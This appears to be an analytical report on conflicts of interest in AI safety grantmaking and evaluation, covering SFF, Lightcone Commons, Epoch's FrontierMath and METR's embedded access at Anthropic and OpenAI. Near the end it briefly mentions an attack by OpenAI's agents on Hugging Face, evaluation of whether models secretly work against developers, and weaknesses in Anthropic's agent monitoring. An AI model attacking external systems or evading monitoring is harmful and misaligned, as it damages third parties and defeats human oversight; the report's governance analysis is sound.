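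The software then simulates the recommenders taking turns giving $1,000 to whichever project each now values most, until the money runs out. If a recommender thinks a project can use $200,000 and the others have already given it that much, her next $1,000 goes to another project.

A project therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to get funded, not a majority. The 2024 results in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) support this. A main panel of six people worked in parallel with two three-person panels focused on freedom and fairness. Of the 80 organizations listed, 54 got money from only one panel. Some of that divergence is deliberate, since SFF gave the panels different aims.

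SFF also added a "synthetic mean recommender" that year, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves. It directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. Recommenders can't block a grant they object to, but they can publicly disown it. Two disowned the grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which still received $119,000.

### Splitting the cost

Donors who want to fund the same project have a reason to hold back and let somebody else pay. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka explains how his platform deals with this. Each participant submits a "funding order", a ranked list showing how far to fund each project before moving to the next. Evaluators rank projects, while funders can rank projects, evaluators or both. Participants who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

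Suppose one funder with $1 million wants a project to have $100,000, and another with $3 million wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, paying $25,000 and $75,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. This removes some of the incentive to wait, though a funder who understates how much he wants a project will still save money.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23, 2026. His tentative list of funders came to about $24 million:

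- Tallinn offered $10 million, on condition that others gave another $10 million.
- Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round goes well.
- Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them.
- The LTFF, then winding down, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offered about $2 million each.
- Two other individuals offered about $300,000 between them.

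Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 60 percent of that total, so the platform initially relies mostly on two donors, although it was built for many.

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and Lightcone charges 3 percent, with lower rates for large funders. At full rates, a $20 million round would pay the evaluators $400,000 and Lightcone $600,000. The evaluators' fee is the same whichever project they choose, so it gives them no reason to favor a particular applicant. But they do have a reason to appeal to funders and to avoid advising donors to keep their money, since an evaluator who persuaded a donor to hold back $1 million would lose $20,000 at the full rate.

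### Conflict rules at the two funds

In the 2021 SFF round, recommenders looked through the applications and declared their conflicts, and the panel voted on each conflict. According to Mowshowitz, a recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund the applicant. He had to recuse himself from Lightcone and the Median Foundation. He agreed that the Median recusal was necessary but was unsure about the Lightcone one, which he believed cost the organization a decent amount of money. He thought recusal generally mattered less than one might expect, because another enthusiast could still fund the project.

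In 2026 he wrote that the core process had stayed the same, so the rule probably still applies, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not mention it on its page for that year's round. A vote by colleagues is a weaker check than review by an outside lawyer, since the colleagues may share the same friends. Outsiders also cannot check much for themselves, because nine of the 24 panel places in the 2024 and 2025 rounds went to people who stayed anonymous.

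A single person also controls much of the access to the panel. An SFF application is guaranteed consideration only if a "speculator" has already given it an advance grant. Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the speculators, who may be anonymous. Recommenders can add other applications, but over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. SFF's page for the 2026 round lists no conflict-of-interest rule for speculators either.

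Tallinn has a potential conflict of his own because he invests in AI companies. His 2024 grants included $204,000 for METR, which tests those companies' models, and $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for laws to regulate them. By leaving recommendations to others, he avoids judging groups that could affect the value of his investments, but neither SFF's 2024 announcement nor its 2026 page gives this as his reason for delegating. Habryka says Tallinn delegates to get variety, recruiting people he respects who see the world quite differently and giving them a lot of latitude.

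The separation is only partial. Tallinn publishes his priorities, has a say in who serves, sets each recommender's weight and can adjust the final grants. In 2021, the recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least. Mowshowitz felt torn between using his own judgment and guessing what Tallinn would want, and between getting the grants he preferred and being invited back.

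Habryka's launch post for Lightcone Commons has no conflict-of-interest rule for evaluators, so nothing in it prevents them from ranking their own employers first. He writes that the platform does not restrict which organizations they recommend and gives nobody a veto over another funder's grants. Conflicts could easily come up, since the first seven evaluators include two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Another evaluator, Caleb Parikh, runs both the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which are also funders in the round.

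Habryka evaluates applications and picks the other evaluators, except those whom funders bring along. He also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which depends on donations. SFF recommended $513,500 for it in 2024.

The platform relies on funders to spot such problems. By default they can see every evaluator's funding order, and they can stop deferring to anyone whose choices look self-serving. Habryka suggests that a donor who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators spend about ten hours reading their work and watching their debates. In that time, a careful donor might notice that an evaluator ranked her own employer first, but unless she tells him, he is less likely to learn that she is close friends with the founder of the project she ranked third.

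### An evaluator with half the budget and a friend

Suppose a funder has $1 million and weights its three evaluators 50, 30 and 20 percent. The evaluators control $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 and spend at rates proportional to those amounts. The first evaluator is a close friend of the director of a small research lab.

1. The first evaluator would fund the lab until it has $400,000 and then give the rest to a fellowship program.
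2. The second would fund a policy institute until it has $200,000, then the lab until it has $100,000, and then give the rest to a forecasting group.
3. The third would fund only the forecasting group.

The table compares the grants that result if the first evaluator takes part as usual, if the funder halves her weight (making the weights 25, 45 and 30 percent), and if she withdraws from decisions about the lab.

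| First evaluator | Lab | Fellowship | Institute | Forecasting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part as usual | $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Has half the weight | $250,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $550,000 |
| Withdraws from the lab's case | $100,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

If the funder halves her weight, the lab gets everything she has left because it is her first choice, and the fellowship loses all its money even though she has no tie to it. Recusal removes only her judgment of the lab, so the second evaluator's lower opinion decides that grant. But if the first evaluator was right about the lab, recusal costs it $300,000. The funder can't choose either remedy unless he knows about the friendship.

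Even after withdrawing, the first evaluator could help her friend. If her answers to the second evaluator's questions persuaded him to put the lab first and raise his limit to $300,000, the lab would get $300,000 without any money from her. She could also help without mentioning the lab. Suppose the second evaluator were willing to give it up to $200,000 but had only $100,000 left after paying for the institute. If she shared the institute's cost, he would save $125,000 and could give the lab the full $200,000. No recusal rule would catch this, because she would be funding a project she has no tie to. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators had many such strategic options in 2021, that he avoided using them, and that he believed his colleagues did too.

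### How many opinions six evaluators provide

Adding evaluators helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* evaluators estimate a project's value, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent evaluators would have variance σ²/*k*, so the *n* evaluators are worth

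*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Six evaluators are worth 3 when *r* is 0.2, and about 1.7 when *r* is 0.5. If *r* stays at 0.5, doubling the panel to twelve raises its worth only to about 1.85, and no panel of any size could be worth more than 2. Two evaluators whose errors were unrelated would do better than the panel of twelve.

Here *r* measures shared error rather than agreement, since six people may agree that a project is excellent because it is. Estimating *r* would require both the evaluators' individual rankings and a later judgment of which projects succeeded, which is rarely available in AI safety. SFF could more easily measure how far discussion draws its recommenders together, by comparing their initial and final curves. The 2024 announcement gives totals only for each panel and the synthetic recommender, though recommenders can publish their own inputs.

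SFF has taken some steps that should lower *r*. In 2021 Tallinn looked for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders, and left part of the selection to chance. The freedom and fairness panels brought in people with different concerns. For 2026, SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each with its own recommenders. These rounds broaden the fund as a whole but add no new opinions on a typical AI safety proposal.

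Lightcone Commons staff rate every application from one to five stars, and evaluators see several of these ratings when they open an application, which could raise *r*. A reader asked Habryka whether the staff would be acting as pre-evaluators and steering money by their own criteria. Evaluators can disregard the stars, but anyone short of time will be tempted to start with the five-star applications.

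The formula also describes an average, but the S-process doesn't average evaluators' judgments, except in the synthetic recommender. It lets each evaluator spend a share of the money on personal favorites, which changes the effect of independence. If six evaluators make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the most enthusiastic will overrate a project by about 1.27 on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to about 0.9. A more varied panel is therefore more likely to include someone who badly overrates a weak project, and also someone who sees the merit of a good one that others have missed.

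Mowshowitz called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When anyone in a group can act alone, the person with the most favorable view decides. He complained that the S-process made it very easy to fund projects that the group as a whole thought very harmful, because it hardly distinguished between "not that great" and "actively terrible". He suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. Recommenders at first had a limited veto, which kept a grant off the public list without stopping it, but they unanimously gave it up because they worried that not using it would look like an endorsement.

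The main protection is that each evaluator can waste only the money the funder assigns to them. A funder who assigns half the budget to one evaluator, as in the example, is much less protected.

### What Mowshowitz says about insiders

Mowshowitz has served on four SFF panels and does not consider himself an effective altruist. In his account of the 2021 round, which allocated $9.6 million, he wrote that effective altruism (EA) had largely captured the process, although SFF has no formal link to the movement. Most of the money went to organizations whose applications had explicit EA branding. Of the five other recommenders, he wrote, only one shared many of his concerns about EA, and most of the rest largely thought in its terms.

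His list of ten ways for an applicant to get more money includes "Associate with insiders without generating clear conflicts of interest." He gave three reasons why this works. Insiders hear about the fund and know how to apply. Recommenders who know an applicant, or know someone they trust who does, can skip checks they have no time for. And recommenders are comfortable with familiar people, who seem likely to follow the rules and avoid embarrassing anyone. The advantage disappears only when the tie is close enough to force a recusal, so a friend of a recommender's friend may have a better chance than the recommender's own friend.

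He gave examples of how this affected decisions. He first thought that Ought, a nonprofit building AI tools for researchers, was probably doing harm. Much of his colleagues' support seemed to come from knowing the people involved, whom he didn't know. He eventually stopped opposing the grant, partly because so many others disagreed with him, though he was never excited enough to fund it himself. He also lost his notes on a proposal called PrivateARPA, and later worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions and wrongly turned it down. Both decisions moved him toward the group, so the six evaluators' opinions carried less information than six independent ones would have.

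He blamed lack of time more than favoritism. Usually at most one person investigated an applicant, and only for a few hours. Some applicants got six- or seven-figure grants with "remarkably little backing those decisions up". He proposed hiring assistants to research every applicant before the recommenders began. A commenter said he had long hoped that volunteer-run funds would try this.

Lightcone has treated personal networks as a qualification for evaluators. For an earlier program, announced in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, it chose about five people for their reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and references. Choosing evaluators this way saves the time that Mowshowitz found scarce, but it also favors insiders.

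One reader thought that phrases like "deeply, deeply wrong" would crowd out Mowshowitz's view that EA was still unusually good compared with the alternatives. He answered that he meant specific things within EA were mistaken, and that this was compatible with EA being unusually good. A student who ran a college EA group asked what Mowshowitz's central disagreements were. Mowshowitz declined to go into detail because he wanted readers to draw their own conclusions. The student replied that people in his position, who knew hardly any EAs outside university, didn't have enough information to do that.

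One applicant, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), also answered Mowshowitz. ALLFED studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and it had used an average of several estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. Mowshowitz reported a complaint that each year without a war is evidence for the lower estimates, and that ALLFED hadn't corrected its figures when someone told it so. ALLFED replied that the study it relied on had already adjusted for the absence of accidental launches, so adjusting again would count the same evidence twice. Elsewhere, Mowshowitz described an applicant, apparently ALLFED, that probably got substantially less money because of such a complaint, even though he calculated that its work had plenty of impact. ALLFED defended itself publicly after the panel had settled the grants.

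Five years later, recommenders were even shorter of time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that the latest SFF panel had more than 200 applications, even after the initial filter. Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, which allows about nine minutes per application if they do nothing else. He often spent far longer and still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though his overall view of it remained positive.

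He joined Lightcone Commons as an evaluator partly because he doesn't have to look at every application. He plans to skip most of those outside his main interests, which should give him more time for the rest. But if other evaluators specialize too, fewer of them will judge each project. A proposal in a narrow field may then depend on one or two people, as proposals usually did at the LTFF.

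## Money, jobs and access from AI companies

AI companies create conflicts of interest beyond the personal ones described so far, because many safety organizations exist to check what those companies do. A company can influence which organizations get money and what they publish through the wealth its shares create, the jobs it offers and the access it gives to its models. The remedies differ, since a donor can sell shares and a grantmaker can turn down a job, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

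### Donors who own part of an AI company

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. Money from these three investors supports SFF, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, which are three of the seven larger funders of AI safety. A fourth, the OpenAI Foundation, holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares.

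*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, reports Moskovitz's pledge to put any returns from his Anthropic stake back into his philanthropy. If he keeps the pledge, he gains nothing personally, but his foundation has more to give away when Anthropic prospers. A law that cut Anthropic's profits would shrink the budget grantmakers might use to support the law's advocates. The effect is probably small, since most of his fortune came from Facebook.

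It isn't clear which way such an interest would push. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help bring in licensing rules for advanced AI that would entrench the few companies able to comply. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules would burden those companies and spare smaller rivals. He also called the idea that the funder or its grantees were after money "misguided". As long as experts disagree about whether a law would help or hurt Anthropic, nobody can infer a financial motive from a funder's support for it.

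Anthropic's founders and staff may give much more than its early investors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match the staff donations. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. At that price, each 1 percent of the company that goes to charity is worth $3.8 billion, nearly four times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But the founders named no recipients, and some of the money will go to other causes.

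Shares like these often reach charities through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately and can choose recipients years later. The charity that holds the account reports which groups received grants, but not which donor recommended each one, so an outsider who sees a grant to a safety nonprofit may not be able to tell that an Anthropic employee recommended it.

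Donors without time to investigate can rely on Longview Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, but neither publishes how much of the money it directs comes from people at AI companies. An adviser with clients at an AI company could find it awkward to recommend a group that campaigns to stop that company, because it has to keep those clients.

One critic on the EA Forum describes a loop. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, and some joined AI companies. The companies became valuable, and the resulting wealth now flows back to the organizations that are supposed to check them. The critic argues that nobody has to give donors an improper order to skew their giving. Donors who work at Anthropic share information, friends and a financial interest, so they will tend to support tests that fit Anthropic's own safety policy over campaigns to restrain the company. The critic compares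 this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest.

The critic admitted that the argument is weakest where it infers a captured field from many people's separate preferences. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and some may well fund its opponents. Governments and foundations outside effective altruism also pay for safety work. The critic made predictions that could settle the matter within five years. If the worry is right, more than 40 percent of AI safety nonprofits' funding will come from Anthropic shares, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The critic also expected METR to grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic.

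Early evidence goes against the prediction about METR. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to *Updates*, its list of announcements. That is more than SFF and Macroscopic Ventures together gave to AI safety in 2025.

### Moves between companies, funders and nonprofits

Holden Karnofsky has held roles at the funder Open Philanthropy and at two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant and later married Daniela Amodei, who is now Anthropic's president. By the time of Politico's investigation, he had stepped down as Open Philanthropy's chief executive to direct its AI strategy. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.

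His move could affect grants in two ways. Before leaving, a funder's employee who hopes for a job at a company may be reluctant to support its critics. Conflict rules handle this badly because colleagues rarely know who is planning to leave. After the move, former colleagues may go easy on their friend's new employer. Rules can handle that better. Coefficient Giving, for example, requires its staff to list close friends and mentors as possible conflicts.

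*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article that gets several funding figures wrong, reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but says no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. The article overlooks the conflict-of-interest policy, although outsiders can't check how the legal team has applied it to Karnofsky's friends.

Some people have held a role at an AI company while working for an organization that influences AI policy. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, a few months after RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND said it had reviewed the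 position for conflicts and described him as a "financially disinterested trustee". Neither man held shares that would gain from a higher valuation, but both had accepted responsibility for Anthropic while holding jobs in which they influenced policy toward it.

Careers also connect funders to lawmakers. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. One fellow joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that could benefit their backers. Horizon's director replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or screen for belief in long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy had earlier written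 that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that it also valued ideological diversity.

People who move into safety roles at AI companies usually receive shares. Some LessWrong commenters have suggested paying them in cash instead, so that a person who judges whether a model is safe doesn't lose a fortune by judging that it isn't. Others worried that paying safety staff less would lead researchers who care about both safety and money to work on making models more powerful. Cash of equal value would avoid that problem, but employers can't know in advance what the shares will be worth.

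People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that her staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to minimize real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. She also disclosed that she had signed a secret agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left. She later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. In 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI said it would release most former staff from such clauses.

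The usual defense of these moves is that few other people can do the work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports Barnes's concern that the number of people able to evaluate AI systems independently is growing too slowly, and that METR has struggled to hire researchers despite having money. Financial regulators, too, recruit from banks. But the shortage also strengthens the conflict of interest, because an evaluator with scarce skills can expect a well-paid offer from a company she is assessing. Selling her old shares would not remove that incentive.

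### How Epoch AI came to keep a secret for OpenAI

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test with hundreds of difficult problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. The best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Epoch kept the problems unpublished because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being good at mathematics. Readers assumed the test was independent.

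On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent on Epoch's benchmark. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

In January 2025 a LessWrong user, meemi, pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had told her they had not known OpenAI would get exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

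Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted the mistake. Until around o3's launch, the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who paid and who could see the problems. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

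Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was finalizing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch could still test any company's models and publish the results. Besiroglu also promised that future contributors would be told more clearly at the start who was paying and who could use the data.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent, lower than OpenAI's own result. The gap does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the company had used a version with more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced. The held-out problems allow a better check. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer owns than on equally hard ones whose solutions the developer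 has never seen, the developer's access has probably inflated the score.

Keeping OpenAI's payment secret did more damage than the payment itself. A test that OpenAI openly paid for could still have been useful, since readers would have known to wait for independent results. Because of the secrecy, the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI, and for the first six weeks readers had no reason to ask who had seen the answers.

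Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger donors, *Funders*, which shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $3.3 million from it earlier in the year, as well as $70,000 in March 2025 for FrontierMath. The list covers donations of $70,000 or more, whereas a commission like OpenAI's is a payment for work. The entries also show that an organization that avoids company money may end up relying on a single philanthropic funder.

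### METR's rules and what they leave out

METR tries to avoid Epoch's problem by not accepting compensation for evaluating companies' models, as it states in *Featured Research*. According to its donation page, it also declines gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, including gifts they direct others to make. Its conflict policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

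Other evaluators set different limits. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit headed by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR also accepts free access and usage. METR's rule on employees does not bar it from taking money from investors. Schmidt Sciences is among its funders, according to Infobae.

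The larger gap is access, because METR can buy access to a model that is already on sale, but only the developer can let it test one that isn't. METR had little bargaining power in its early pilots. Barnes has said that the pilots did not provide meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left METR with no formal authority to warn anyone. To keep readers from assuming it was monitoring every company, METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an Alignment Forum post, that it had no formal arrangements with companies to evaluate their models.

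METR has nevertheless published findings that companies would not have welcomed. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. After reading the report and some unpublished material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The previous year, METR had agreed with Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk.

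Five months after the critical review, Anthropic gave METR more access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require certain narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

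The first major report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared in November. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to read it. Readers who can't see that evidence have to trust METR's judgment, so they have reason to care about METR's ties to Anthropic.

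METR has disclosed some of those ties itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some company staff. Gyges argues that METR is not independent by the standard for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's statement doesn't specify whether the six embedded staff have such ties. METR could assign people without them if it has enough qualified staff.

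### Who chose the evaluators promised in September

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies have since chosen their own evaluators and negotiated the terms with them.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
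|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can redact some evidence |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model behavior and resistance to attack | Anthropic pays, and the two firms run a joint business |
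| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can't freely publish what staff say |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

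Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it. Accenture fits this standard poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, while the nonprofits Anthropic was talking to would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have also had a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with an AI company should be embedded in it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it would still have a commercial reason to keep its partner happy.

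OpenAI announced its four evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them good picks but said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Access to staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes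 it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI may make employees more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. The company fired the safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to evaluators,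 who rely on employees to tell them what to look for.

### The case against evaluators, and the replies

Some critics think that outside evaluation does more harm than good. One, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations matter only if a law forces companies to act on bad results. Without such a law, he says, outsiders have to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. He adds that evaluators need the companies' permission to work and hire from the same circles, so the public mistakes their silence about extinction for reassurance. He has a stake in the argument too, since he recommends that donors fund ControlAI instead.

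Commenters replied that some laws exist, including the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice calls for external evaluation of the riskiest models. Lawmakers also find it easier to require testing when somebody already knows how to do it. One commenter thought critics should look at what evaluators have done instead of who their roommates were. The critic answered that companies hide much of what they do, so ties are useful evidence but not proof.

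The critic has a point when the public can't see the evidence, as with the redacted parts of METR's report. When the evidence is public, readers can learn more about METR from a review such as its May one than from a list of its staff's friends. He also reports that insiders told him they can't criticize companies publicly without losing access. He doesn't name them or describe a case, and METR's experience with Anthropic is a counterexample.

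### What would show influence

Nobody has publicly identified a safety grant that a funder changed to suit an AI company. Politico documented many ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies but no such decision. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

The most direct evidence that a funder penalizes critics of AI companies would be internal records, such as a memo that counts criticism of Anthropic against an applicant. A leak, lawsuit or audit could reveal one. Researchers could also compare how often a funder approves similar proposals from critics and non-critics, but funders generally keep rejections private and the numbers are small. If a funder approved 40 percent of ordinary applications and 30 percent of equally good ones from groups that want binding limits on the companies, a researcher would need about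 350 applications of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent significance level. SFF's latest panel had just over 200 applications in total.

Individual cases can be read either way. Tallinn's 2024 grant to the Center for AI Policy paid for lobbying to regulate companies like the one he had invested in, which suggests that his shares did not determine his funding decision. The rejections that followed in 2025 are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's doubts about the group's political skill could be justified, but a funder protecting a company could have given the same reasons.

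Influence through access should be easier to detect, since there are often drafts, redactions and dates to compare. If evaluators regularly lost access soon after publishing bad news, that would be strong evidence of influence. METR's case is evidence against this, but it is one evaluator, and Anthropic was under unusual public pressure when it expanded METR's access. An evaluator might also soften a conclusion to avoid a quarrel before publishing it, and only its drafts would show that. METR published both the original and updated versions of its May review, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can at least check the changes between them.

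## Deference to founders and the cost of public criticism

An evaluator who takes no company's money may still defer to someone else, adopting that person's conclusion because of who they are, without checking the reasons. Everyone does this on most subjects because nobody has time to check everything. But in AI safety, many people defer to the same few, who may have founded the organizations being evaluated or advised their funders. People who disagree with those few also have reasons to keep quiet.

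### How a few people's opinions spread

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularize the worry that a misaligned AI could kill everyone. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from their early work, so newcomers often learn to describe the problem in those terms before they meet anyone who describes it differently. Yudkowsky is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging.

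Recruitment spreads the same opinions. About ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, complained in *Doing EA Better* (2023) that introductory reading lists drew on a handful of authors, mainly Bostrom and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. New members could easily conclude that nobody outside the movement had written anything useful. People who found the reading unconvincing probably never joined, so agreement among members is weaker evidence that their opinions are correct.

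The forums add to the effect by giving established users more voting power. According to the same authors, some users of the EA Forum had 10 or even 16 times the voting power of others, and the site hid comments whose scores fell too low. A score of −5 from 15 votes could mean that ten people disliked a comment and five liked it, or that 13 people liked it and two senior users, with nine points each, voted it down. The authors wanted one vote per person. Their own post, which runs to over 20,000 words and attacks the movement's leadership, reached 261 points, so the weighting does not always bury such criticism.

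Deference can also make a group look more united than it is. Suppose three researchers discuss the chance of an AI catastrophe. The first thinks it is 60 percent and says so. The second would have said 10 percent, but she averages her figure with his and says 35. The third would also have said 10 percent, but he averages his figure with the two he has heard and also says 35. A listener hears 60, 35 and 35, which average about 43 percent, while the researchers' separate opinions average about 27. The first researcher's opinion has two-thirds of the weight in the listener's average, because the other two answers include it.

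It would help if people reported the estimate they would give without deferring to others. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum post about when advanced AI will arrive, says he usually does this to avoid "deference cascades", though he finds his own view hard to isolate because he formed it by talking to many people. It would also help if people named those they rely on. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke advised people without time to form their own view to explain whose view they had adopted and how, instead of just giving a date.

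Clarke's advice assumes that people know when they are deferring, but a commenter on the post doubted this. Someone who hears a technical reason why AI is a certain number of years away may believe the reason persuaded them, when they just trusted the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this often.

### The complaint about "value-alignment"

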